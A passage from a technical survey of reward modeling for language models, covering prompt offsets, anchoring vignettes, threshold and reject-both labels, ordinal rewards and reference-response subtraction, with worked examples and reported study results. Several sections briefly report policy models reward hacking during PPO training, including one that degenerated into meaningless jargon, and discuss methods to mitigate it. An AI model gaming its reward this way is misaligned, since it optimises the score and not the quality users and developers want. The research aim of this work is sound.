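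Comparisons across prompts may even be easier in one respect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, that the expected quality gap between two responses is larger when they come from different prompts, which makes correct labels more likely. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and the prompts' averages also have a standard deviation of 1, the typical gap is 1.4 within a prompt and 2 across prompts. The proof assumes that annotators can judge quality as well across prompts as within them.

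Experiments on visual quality are somewhat encouraging. In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between ratings and scores from comparisons, but it varied with the content. Adding comparisons between different content brought the scores closer to the ratings and narrowed the confidence intervals. But two pictures are probably easier to compare than a recipe and a contract, since someone may choose the contract simply because they think legal questions matter more.

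The choice of which references to compare also matters. Suppose annotators link 100 prompts in a chain, comparing each prompt's reference with the next one's, and give 20 labels per link. If the references are about equally good, each link has a standard error of about 0.45 Bradley-Terry units. The standard error between the first prompt and the last is then about 4.4 units, too large for the comparison to be useful. If annotators instead compare every reference with the same central one, any two prompts are at most two links apart, and the standard error between them is at most about 0.6.

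For factual prompts, a general rubric seems the best of these options, since outsiders can check whether an answer is true. For open-ended prompts, comparisons between references avoid the problem of different thresholds and require labels only for the references. Using two of the methods together would also help find mistakes. If experts give two references the same grade but annotators prefer one 80 percent of the time, at least one of the methods is wrong about that pair.

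### Judging references and new responses alike

Response consistency should be easier to achieve with preference labels than in health surveys. People in England who were out of work may have had a reason to exaggerate their memory problems, but annotators have no such reason to misrate a chatbot's answer. Eckman and colleagues note that labelers usually judge something outside themselves, but that human feedback often aims to capture personal opinions, so labeling differs from surveys only in degree.

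Annotators' standards can also drift during a session. Eckman and colleagues describe contrast effects, in which a very hateful post makes later ones seem milder, and cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later. If annotators rate the fixed responses only at the start of a session and their thresholds then rise by half a point, later responses will look half a point worse than they are, even after the correction. Spreading the fixed responses randomly through the session would help. Having several versions at each level would also help, because annotators who recognize a repeated response may treat it as a test and take more care than usual.

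King and colleagues recommend that the person in a vignette should resemble the respondent in everything except the level being measured. Likewise, a reference response should resemble the new responses in length, format and style. Suppose the references are plain text and the new responses have neat headings, and annotators' liking for headings adds 0.5 to the log odds in every comparison. The log odds in the earlier example become 2.697 and −0.347. They still differ by 3.044, but the position rises from 0.72 to 0.89. If the developer doesn't count headings as quality, every new response to that prompt looks better than it is.

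### Agreeing about the references

Vignette equivalence is the more doubtful assumption. Eckman and colleagues divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and fitting the judgment to the available answers. Vignettes correct for differences in the last step, but annotators who disagree about what makes a response good differ in the earlier steps.

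Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the low reference is a refusal to answer. On a scale from 0 to 10, one group of annotators puts the refusal at 2 because they consider it unhelpful, and another puts it at 6 because they consider it prudent. Both groups put the high reference at 8 and a new response at 7. The first group's choices place the new response at (7 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.83, and the second group's at (7 − 6)/(8 − 6) = 0.50. The groups agree about the new response, so this difference comes entirely from their views of the refusal. In the rating design, the model would treat the second group's high rating of the refusal as leniency and wrongly lower its estimates for everything else that group rated.

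*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference annotation typically has no true label, because annotators may legitimately prefer different things. Even one person can see the same response in two ways. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a chatbot's neutral answer to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model, which one annotator rated 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, and that ambiguity would make a response like it a bad anchor.

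Equivalence can also fail because annotators know different things. A lawyer would consider a legal answer poor if it cites a repealed statute, but the same answer may look excellent to everyone else. This problem also rules out vignettes in educational testing.

The safest references therefore differ in ways that all annotators can notice and care about, such as leaving out half of what the user asked for. Developers can test candidate references by asking different groups of annotators to choose between them. If one group prefers a refusal to a full answer and another doesn't, developers should drop the refusal. But, like the distance test in the English health survey, this test can't detect a group that sees every reference as one point better than other people do.

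These precautions limit what the references can measure. References that everyone agrees about will mostly cover completeness and accuracy, but developers often collect preference labels to learn about qualities people disagree about, such as tone and caution.

### Trials so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies survey vignettes to preference labels. In such an experiment, human annotators would rate a common set of fixed responses, and researchers would use those ratings to correct the preference data.

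Eckman and colleagues recommend bringing other survey methods into data labeling. These include testing instructions on a few people before using them, showing items in random order, recording how long annotators spend on each screen, and including some items with known labels. Their list does not include anchoring vignettes. They also describe an experiment in which survey findings carried over to annotation. When annotators judged hate speech and offensive language on separate screens instead of one, they reported more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better. *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical adjustment for cases where annotators don't represent the wider population. It changes how much weight each kind of annotator gets, but doesn't measure how strict any annotator is.

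Other studies use vignettes or fixed items for different purposes. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators read a short vignette about a public dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery, but only to start an interview about their own experience. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies fixed questions used to check preference annotators. It gives each annotator a score, which is 1 for someone who follows the ideal Bradley-Terry model and 0 for someone who answers at random. The score measures discrimination, so Ana and Ben could both score 1 despite their different thresholds.

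Researchers have done more with AI judges, which can rate thousands of fixed items cheaply. *Rating the Raters* (2026) takes comments that people have already rated for hate speech, holds their scores at the values from those ratings, and estimates how AI raters use the scale. The comments therefore serve as vignettes with known levels. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the judge a scored example before it rates anything. The example is meant to make the judge use the scale more consistently, whereas a vignette measures how the judge uses it.

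*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested how many anchors a correction needs. It rescaled AI judges' scores with a straight line fitted to human-rated items, and repeated this with 500 random samples. With fewer than about 40 items, the 95 percent interval for the benefit included zero. A handful of vignettes can be enough for a survey, partly because it averages over thousands of respondents, but correcting one judge's ratings may take many more.

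The study by Guerra and colleagues is the closest match to the rating design. Six AI judges rated short answers from 1 to 5, and a statistical model estimated each judge's severity and discrimination along with the quality of the answers. Guerra and colleagues used one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from three benchmarks as anchors. They set the quality of every correct anchor to 1.5 and of every wrong one to −1.5. This assumes that references are equal in quality across prompts, which is plausible for the correct answers, but some wrong answers are surely worse than others.

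The anchors also raised a problem with response consistency. Judges saw the correct answer when they rated the anchors used to set the scale, but not when they rated new answers. They were also told to rate the anchors for agreement with the correct answer and the new answers for truthfulness. To check how much these differences mattered, Guerra and colleagues had four small open-weight models rate the anchors both ways.

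| Average rating | Judges saw the correct answer | Judges did not see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct anchors | 4.90 | 3.91 |
| Wrong anchors | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| Difference | 3.30 | 1.59 |

The two-vignette formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. A new answer as good as the correct anchor should have a position of 1. Judges who haven't seen the correct answer give it 3.91 on average, so its calculated position is (3.91 − 1.60)/(4.90 − 1.60) = 0.70. An answer as bad as the wrong anchor gets 0.22 instead of 0. The calculated gap between good and bad answers is therefore only about half the true gap. Guerra and colleagues' model is more elaborate, so its errors may differ in size, but it also takes its scale from anchors that the judges rated under easier conditions.

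The usual statistical checks did not reveal the problem, because the model's estimates were stable. Guerra and colleagues recommend setting aside some items of known quality and distrusting the scale if judges can't tell the good ones from the bad. The mismatch is easy to fix with human annotators, who can rate fixed and new responses in the same session, with the same instructions and without an answer key.

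## Reward models trained with quality thresholds

Developers can also supplement pairwise labels with judgments of single responses, without asking annotators to rate fixed responses. An annotator might say that one response is good, or that neither response in a pair is good enough to use. These judgments determine the prompt offsets if all annotators mean the same thing by "good", a condition that several recent reward models depend on.

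### Letting annotators reject both responses

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject both responses in a comparison instead of picking the better one. Wang and colleagues offered a similar option in HelpSteer2-Preference but left those labels out of the data, whereas Rho and Lee train on them.

As in Louviere's question about important items, the bar counts as another item with a score of 0. A response's score R is its own value minus C(x), the value of rejecting everything for prompt x. For two responses a and b,

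P(choose a) = exp(R_a) / (1 + exp(R_a) + exp(R_b))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_a) + exp(R_b)).

Dividing the first line by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R_a = log(P(choose a) / P(reject both)).

The score is the log-odds that annotators accept the response rather than reject it, so a positive score means acceptance is more likely. The table shows two prompts that are indistinguishable under ordinary preference labels.

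| | Recipe prompt | Legal prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of the two responses | 1 and 0 | −1 and −2 |
| Annotators who choose the first response | 57.6% | 24.5% |
| Annotators who choose the second response | 21.2% | 9.0% |
| Annotators who reject both | 21.2% | 66.5% |
| Preference for the first, ignoring rejections | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adding 2 to both legal scores would not change the last row, but it would lower the predicted rejection rate from 66.5 to 21.2 percent, which would not match the labels.

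The zero point depends on how the developer collects and handles the labels. The model treats each response as a separate chance for the annotator to find something acceptable, so if two nearly identical responses both have a score of 0, it predicts that a third of annotators will reject both. But someone who dislikes one will usually dislike the other, so the real figure would be closer to half, and the fitted scores would be about 0.7 too low. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar alternatives would require a more complex model. Survey respondents also chose "none of these" far more often when it was a separate question, so the option's wording and layout probably matter too.

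Rebalancing the data would also shift the zero point of the scores. Suppose annotators reject both responses 60 percent of the time, and the developer resamples the data until rejections make up only a third. Under Rho and Lee's formula for this bias, every score rises by log 3, or about 1.1, so a response with a true score of −1 would count as acceptable.

### Stopping when a response is good enough

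In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system shows the one with the highest reward score. On a hard prompt, all N may be bad. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 1 percent of bad responses a positive score. The chance that at least one of 32 bad responses gets a positive score is then 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5 percent, and this chance rises with N.

Rho and Lee instead have the language model write responses in batches. The system stops after any batch if the best score so far is above a threshold. If no response has passed by the last batch, the system can decline to answer or hand the question to a person.

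They propose two settings. The fast setting uses a threshold of 0 throughout. The strict setting raises the threshold as the number of responses grows, according to

F(τ_N)^N = F(0),

where F(r) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score r or lower. In the example above, F(0) is 0.99. With 32 responses, the threshold has to be so high that only about one bad response in 3,200 exceeds it, which keeps the chance of accepting any of them at 1 percent. To find hard prompts, the researchers generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and kept those for which the reward model gave almost no positive scores. This selection has a weakness, because a prompt whose bad responses the reward model consistently overrates will not look hard.

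The experiment used simulated annotators. A small language model continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1 by how positive it was. Rejection had a score of 0, and the researchers added random noise before recording each choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 choices. The counts in the table add up to 2,000 decisions for each method.

| | Best of 32 | Two batches of 16, strict setting | Two batches of 16, fast setting |
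| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable responses accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Unacceptable responses rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Acceptable responses accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Acceptable responses rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |

With ordinary best-of-N sampling, the number of bad responses accepted doubled from 104 to 210 as N rose from 1 to 32, although the average quality of the selected responses improved. The strict setting accepted 70 percent fewer bad responses than ordinary best-of-32 sampling, but it also rejected a third of the acceptable ones. The fast setting cut the average time by about 23 percent, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but accepted slightly more bad responses than the baseline, so a developer has to choose between speed and fewer bad responses.

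These counts test whether a positive score means the same thing for different prompts, which is one part of cross-prompt calibration, but they don't test probability calibration. The simulation also used the same threshold for every prompt, a sentiment score of 0, so it didn't test the model on thresholds that vary by prompt, which C(x) is meant to handle.

### When each prompt has its own bar

Rho and Lee expect the quality threshold, C(x), to vary by prompt. They suggest that annotators will reject more answers to a factual question that demands precision than to a creative one, where small errors are tolerable. The reward model learns only the difference between a response's value and the threshold, and does not estimate C(x) separately.

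Suppose a legal answer has a quality of 6.5 and a recipe has a quality of 5, but annotators want at least 7 from legal answers and only 4 from recipes. Relative to these thresholds, the legal answer scores −0.5 and the recipe scores 1. A developer using these scores to decide which answers to show would correctly withhold the legal answer and show the recipe, but using them to select the highest-quality responses for training would wrongly favor the recipe. The outside option therefore gives every prompt a meaningful zero, but it doesn't put responses to different prompts on a common scale of quality.

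Distances from zero are also hard to compare across prompts. If annotators judge legal answers less consistently, their choices are closer to random and all the legal scores shrink toward 0. A legal answer that scores 0.5 could be as far above its quality threshold as a recipe that scores 1. This shrinkage doesn't change a score's sign, but it might change how responses to different prompts rank against each other.

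### Mean and spread from two thresholds

A single threshold also leaves it unclear whether a response that most people accept is slightly above the threshold in everyone's opinion, or far above it on average with a lot of disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) separates these cases with two thresholds. It uses Thurstone's model, in which each response has its own mean quality r and standard deviation s.

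They first prove that preference labels alone can't determine r and s. A constant added to every mean cancels, as before, and so does a positive number c that multiplies all the means and standard deviations:

(c·r_a − c·r_b) / √(c²·s_a² + c²·s_b²) = (r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²).

The proof uses one constant and one multiplier for the whole dataset. When annotators compare responses only within prompts, the same algebra allows a different constant and multiplier for each prompt, so both the level and the unit can vary between prompts.

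Now suppose people also say whether each response reaches a low threshold τ_1 and a high threshold τ_2. The share who say that it reaches threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k) / s).

Let z_k be the number for which Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then

r − τ_1 = s · z_1

r − τ_2 = s · z_2.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r, which gives

s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2)

r = τ_1 + s · z_1.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7, and 84.1 percent of people say that response A reaches the low one while 30.9 percent say it reaches the high one. Then z_1 is 1 and z_2 is −0.5, so the standard deviation s is 3/1.5 = 2 and the mean r is 4 + 2 = 6. If the shares for response B are 97.7 and 15.9 percent, z_1 is 2 and z_2 is −1, so s is 1 and r is again 6. The two responses are equally good on average, but opinions of A vary twice as much. The low threshold alone is not enough to determine r and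 s, since 84.1 percent also fits a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.

The thresholds serve the same purpose as the low and high references in the comparison design. Like vignettes, they are less informative if they are too close together or too extreme.

### How the two-threshold model performed

Existing preference datasets rarely include labels of this kind, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI. They used a reward model from the Skywork series and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and completeness, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. For each of the three models, they set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores, so roughly a quarter of responses counted as bad and a quarter as good.

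The reward models were trained on four datasets with several votes for each pair. The votes came from ten reward models in PersonalLLM and from people in the other three datasets. The baselines were two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on the share of votes for each response and one on the majority's choice, and a model that estimates r and s without thresholds. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for the smallest reward models, which have one billion parameters, with the Brier score in parentheses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25.

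| Training data | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Mean and spread, no thresholds | Thresholds from Skywork | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 44.7% (0.264) | 48.1% (0.264) | 67.0% (0.216) | 55.6% (0.240) |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% (0.204) | 68.7% (0.219) | 74.9% (0.200) | 73.5% (0.206) |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% (0.222) | 65.7% (0.237) | 71.6% (0.205) | 70.0% (0.220) |
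| PersonalLLM | 71.3% (0.239) | 70.6% (0.236) | 71.7% (0.210) | 71.7% (0.216) |

The large gain on MultiPref is partly due to a weak baseline. The Bradley-Terry model trained on majority choices reached 58.6 percent there, better than the model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's thresholds. The threshold models with eight billion parameters scored 80.7 to 83.1 percent on MultiPref, compared with 78.3 percent for the best baseline. Their advantage nearly disappeared on HelpSteer2, where they scored 87.6 to 88.8 percent and the best baseline scored 88.2. Differences on a second benchmark of human preferences were mostly a point or two. The smallest models lost little accuracy when given only half of the threshold labels, and they still outperformed nearly all the baselines.

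The Brier score reflects both accuracy and probability calibration, but results on RewardBench contain no information about cross-prompt calibration.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models, trained on MultiPref, to improve a small language model. A separate, larger reward model judged the results on 500 prompts. In best-of-N sampling with up to 64 responses, the threshold models selected better responses than the baselines did. Selection improved further when the researchers penalized disagreement, for example by ranking responses by r − s instead of r. In the earlier example, this penalty would give A a score of 4 and B a score of 5. In training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the threshold models remained stable, while two of the three baselines soon led to reward hacking. These results are useful, but the judge was another AI model,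 and neither test required scores to be comparable across prompts.

### Identification or extra information?

The improvement on RewardBench can't come directly from identifying the level and unit of the scores, because versions of r and s that differ only in level and unit predict the same preferences. Thresholds might help indirectly, by making training more stable or by preventing the model from attributing a quality gap to disagreement.

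A more obvious explanation is that the threshold labels contain new information about which responses are better. If Skywork's model puts one response in the top quarter and the other in the bottom quarter, it has effectively labeled the pair. The models that supplied the labels were also good at picking the better response. On RewardBench, Skywork's model was 93.1 percent accurate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7 percent. Among the smallest reward models, Skywork's labels gave the best accuracy on three datasets and tied for the best on the fourth, as one would expect if the reward models were learning from a more accurate model.

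The teacher's quality doesn't fully explain the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the weakest of the three teachers, but the eight-billion-parameter model trained with its labels on MultiPref reached 83.1 percent, higher than both Flash itself and the model trained with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's labels. The reward model must have combined the human votes with the threshold labels instead of just copying Flash. But combining two imperfect sources can give better results than either one alone, even if the model hasn't identified absolute quality.

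The experiment lacks a fair baseline because only the threshold models received the extra labels. A fair baseline would give a Bradley-Terry model the same information, for instance by adding a preference label whenever one response to a prompt is "good" and another is "bad". If that model did as well as the threshold models, the thresholds would have contributed only information about the order of responses.

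The labels also don't fit the proof well. The proof requires them to vary as people's opinions do, so that a controversial response sometimes passes a threshold and sometimes fails. But Fang and colleagues compared one fixed score for each response with the thresholds, so a response always gets the same labels. Its q_1 and q_2 are therefore each 0 or 1, and the formulas have no finite solution for those values. The reward model can still estimate a spread by generalizing across similar responses, but this spread partly measures how hard the AI's scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

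The strongest evidence for identification comes from a simulation in which the researchers knew the true means and spreads and drew the threshold labels from the same distribution as the preferences. The two-threshold model recovered both quantities and the models without thresholds did not, so the method works when its assumptions hold. With the Skywork labels, even the common level is doubtful. Skywork's reward models learn from preference pairs, so their scores include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and a single threshold on those scores carries the offsets into the labels.

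### Good, normal and bad on a nine-point scale

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes an ordinal reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to those digits. The probability of preferring one response is the probability that its rating is higher. Suppose the first response gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while the second gets a 6 or a 4 with equal probability. An 8 is higher than both of the second response's possible ratings, and a 5 is higher only than the 4, so the first response's rating is higher with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

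A bounded scale doesn't determine the absolute level of the ratings. If every rating in the example were 2 points lower, the probability would still be 0.8. Training on preferences alone also pushes the preferred response's rating toward 9 and the other's toward 1, even if both responses are poor.

To prevent this, the researchers added the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" for ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. When a normal response is preferred to a bad one, the basic version of the training rewards the model for rating the normal response 4–6 and the bad one 1–3. Any ratings within those ranges count equally, so this version doesn't push the two ratings further apart. The final version does, because it also counts some neighboring combinations.

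Across four model sizes, the level labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 points, although accuracy on questions with verifiable answers rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The researchers suspect that noise in the labels, which came from an AI with simple manual correction, limited the gains elsewhere. Results improved more consistently with finer human labels for role-playing conversations. The highest-scoring response was "good" for 55.8 percent of questions with the level labels, compared with 54.1 percent without them and 51.2 percent for a Bradley-Terry model.

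The effect on absolute quality was larger. The study measured calibration by grouping the ratings into the three levels and comparing the model's confidence in a level with how often that level was correct. The average gap was 26.7 percent for the untrained language model, 10.6 percent after training on preferences, and 5.2 percent after training on both preferences and level labels. This is statistical calibration for absolute levels instead of preferences, so it also bears on whether scores agree across prompts. GPT-4o and people had verified the correct levels, so the result also depends on their standards.

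Experts also selected 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. The model with level labels mostly rated the good responses 7–9 and the bad ones 1–3. The model trained only on preferences already tended to put the two groups on opposite sides of 5, although preferences don't determine the level. This probably came from the underlying language model, which had learned what a rating of 8 out of 9 usually means. Clearly good and clearly bad responses are easy to separate, though, so a developer choosing a bar for acceptable responses would also want to see how the model rates middling ones.

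### Satisfaction inferred from conversations

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses no annotators. It draws on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and infers what a user thought of an answer from the user's next message. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82 percent expressed no clear opinion, 17 percent were negative and only 1 percent were positive. A language model sorted the messages into five levels, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous middle one. That left 186,000 responses, scored 1 if the user rejected the answer, 2 if the user corrected an error, 3 if the user engaged positively and 4 if the user expressed satisfaction.

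The reward model estimates three probabilities, that the score y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The penalty in training is the sum of the usual penalties for these three yes-or-no questions. The reward is the expected score,

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Like training on ordinary ratings, this training penalizes a shift in one prompt's scores.

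The larger of two models, with eight billion parameters, scored 86.0 percent on RewardBench, while conventional reward models in the comparison scored as high as 95.1 percent. On RM-Bench's hard questions, where an attractive style can hide a wrong answer, the larger model scored 69.7 percent and the best of the others scored 62.8 percent. Judging responses one at a time can evidently produce a competitive ranking, but not the best one on every benchmark.

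User satisfaction is an imperfect measure of quality, since users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model find and correct the 572 labels affected, 0.3 percent of the data. When they trained the smaller model without these corrections, its accuracy on sensitive prompts where refusal was correct fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. On harmless prompts where the helpful answer was correct, its accuracy rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent. The corrections had changed how the model scored refusals relative to all other answers.

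*WildReward* is unusual in testing both senses of calibration. For probability calibration, the researchers used half of the test data to fit a conversion from the score difference between two responses to a probability, then checked the probabilities against accuracy. Because of this fitting, the test would not have penalized the model for scores on the wrong scale. They found that larger score differences went with higher accuracy.

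To test consistency across prompts, Peng and colleagues checked whether the score of a single response could predict if a user had reacted positively or negatively. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen response with a positive reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a negative reaction. They report that their model did significantly better than conventional reward models. This is the right kind of test for prompt offsets, but it favors a model trained to predict the same reactions. A model could also do well by learning which topics attract complaints, without judging the answers accurately.

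### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Studies that compare training objectives usually train each one on different data. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the matched ratings and preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained regression models to predict the ratings by minimizing squared error, and Bradley-Terry models to predict the preferences. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

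| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

In the weighted version, a pair labeled "much better" counts three times as much as one labeled "slightly better". Training on ratings and then on preferences did best. Exaggerating the changes from the second stage of training raised the figure to 94.1 percent.

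The scores themselves were much less alike. Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated, meaning that they usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, where 4 is perfectly helpful. This is closest to cross-prompt calibration, but they supported it with the range of the scores and did not measure the error. The best combined model, which began as a regression model, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. Bradley-Terry training did not require the model to preserve the original scale, so its scores no longer gave usable information about the level of quality. Wang and colleagues recommend the regression model for filtering training data with a fixed threshold. To keep both the order and the level, a developer would need to train on ratings and preferences together, or at least keep the ratings in the second stage.

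### One threshold for every annotator

None of these models gives each annotator separate thresholds, although survey researchers designed vignettes to correct for differences in people's thresholds. Rho and Lee's threshold depends on the prompt but not on the annotator. The ordinal model uses the same boundary between "normal" and "good" for everyone, and a demanding WildChat user counts the same as an easygoing one.

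If annotators receive prompts at random, some of the error averages out. If their thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average threshold of three annotators has a standard error of 0.58 points, and this error carries into that prompt's offset. Adding annotators to the dataset doesn't reduce the error for a prompt that only three of them judged, although a reward model may smooth it out by learning from similar prompts. Peng and colleagues found that, for the same amount of data, labels from ten times as many users produced better models. But their users chose their own topics, so adding users would not remove a difference in strictness between, say, lawyers and cooks.

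The two-threshold model has an additional problem, because differences in people's thresholds affect the threshold labels but not the direct comparisons. Suppose people's perceptions of each response vary with a standard deviation of 1, and their thresholds do too. From the threshold labels, the formula then gives a spread of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 instead of 1. For two responses 1 point apart, that spread implies that people will choose the better one 69 percent of the time, but in direct comparisons they would choose it 76 percent of the time. The fitted model would fall between the two figures and count some of the differences in strictness as disagreement about quality.

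Using a single AI judge removes the differences between annotators, but the judge may still be stricter about legal answers than about recipes. The developer couldn't detect this without responses of known quality on both topics.

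## Subtracting the score of reference responses

Threshold labels take extra work from annotators or an AI judge, whereas reference responses provide an anchor without new labels. A fixed language model writes one or more reference responses to each prompt. The developer scores these and the new responses with the same reward model, then subtracts the average reference score for that prompt from each new response's score.

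### What cancels

If r(x, y) is the raw score of response y to prompt x, and v_1, …, v_m are the reference responses to that prompt, the centered score is

s(x, y) = r(x, y) − (r(x, v_1) + … + r(x, v_m)) / m.

Subtracting the reference responses' score cancels the prompt offset exactly, because the offset is part of every score. The order of the new responses and the gaps between them stay the same.

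Subtracting the average reference score also removes part of the real difference in quality between prompts. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts every difference in quality between responses to the same prompt, so that r(x, y) is the response's quality plus the prompt offset. The centered score is then the response's quality minus the average quality of the references. The references' centered scores therefore average zero for every prompt, whether the references are excellent recipes or useless contracts.

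| | Recipe | Legal answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the new response | 8 | 5 |
| Prompt offset | 0 | 4 |
| Raw score | 8 | 9 |
| Average quality of the references | 7.5 | 4 |
| Average raw score of the references | 7.5 | 8 |
| Centered score | 0.5 | 1 |

The raw scores wrongly favor the legal answer because of its offset. The centered scores also favor it, because its references are poor. Like the comparison design, subtraction assumes that references for different prompts are equally good, but here no person checks that assumption.

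Subtracting the references' average score replaces the prompt offset with an error equal to the references' average quality. Scores therefore become more comparable across prompts only if that quality varies less from prompt to prompt than the offset does. Using few references also adds noise. If the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, a single reference shifts that prompt's scores by a random error of about 1, and the average of twelve references shifts them by about 0.3.

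### Steadier training

Most work on reference subtraction concerns RLHF, where the offset doesn't change the best achievable model but can make it harder to reach. Suppose a language model writes responses C and D half the time each, with scores of 3 and 2. A simple training method multiplies the score of each sampled response by the direction that makes that response more likely. For a parameter that moves probability from D to C, the direction is +0.5 for C and −0.5 for D. The step is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 when the model writes C and −0.5 × 2 = −1 when it writes D. The average step is 0.25 toward C, but the steps for C and D go in opposite directions. If the developer first subtracts 2.5 from both scores, the step is 0.25 for both responses.

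Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea with reference responses in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before training, the starting model writes several baseline responses to each prompt. The "contrastive reward" used during training is the new response's score minus the baselines' average score.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, with and without the subtraction, and compared the responses. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and people decided the cases where it called a tie or changed its verdict. With five baseline responses, the model trained with subtraction won on 48.0 percent of helpfulness prompts and lost on 29.5 percent. With one baseline, it won on 40.2 percent and lost on 37.3 percent. More baselines may help, but the test used only about 100 prompts, so the 18.5-point margin with five baselines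 has a standard error of roughly 9 points. In a larger test on two dialogue datasets, scored by a separate reward model, the model trained with subtraction had win rates of only 54.4 and 51.8 percent.

Shen and colleagues also write that the method calibrates training to the difficulty of the task. Here "calibrates" refers to how much each prompt influences training, not to whether scores for different prompts agree. They found larger improvements on prompts where the starting model's responses scored low. Those prompts may have been difficult, or may only have had low offsets.

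### A bounded reward

To limit reward hacking, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, combine the subtraction with a function that levels off. Their reward is

(σ(r − r_1) + … + σ(r − r_m)) / m,

where r is the new response's score and r_1, …, r_m are the scores of the references, which the starting model writes. Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response would be preferred to that reference. A response 1 point above a single reference gets a reward of 0.73, one 4 points above it gets 0.98, and no response can get more than 1.

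In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with PPO and had another AI model compare its responses with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward in training | Win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| log σ of the centered score | 47.6% |
| Raw score, rescaled to the range seen so far | 67.0% |
| σ of the centered score | 70.8% |

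Training on raw scores ruined the model. One of its answers was a string of technical and aerospace terms with almost no meaning. But rescaling, which uses no references, did nearly as well as the new reward, so the references can't explain most of the improvement.

References do matter once the developer has chosen the function σ. This reward did much worse without subtraction than with even one reference. A likely reason is that raw scores can start where σ is almost flat. At a score of 6, its slope is about a hundredth of its slope at 0, so a better response gets hardly any extra reward. Subtraction puts scores near 0 at the start of training. Using ten references instead of one made little difference.

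On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores collapsed for two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while the new reward kept training stable. It made little difference for Qwen3-4B-Base, which was also stable with raw scores. The effect was also smaller with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward, so an offset shared by the group cancels even without references. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve a model's best performance during training. It mainly keeps performance high for longer, which makes it easier to stop at a good point.

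They also checked the reward model's probability calibration by comparing its average preference for the new responses over the references with the win rate that an AI judge reported. The two rose together up to a preference of about 0.8, and above that the relationship weakened. The new reward doesn't fix this, because it leaves the reward model unchanged and only makes training push the language model less strongly toward very high scores. It also doesn't put prompts on a common scale, since the references may still differ in quality from prompt to prompt.

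### Predicting the offset

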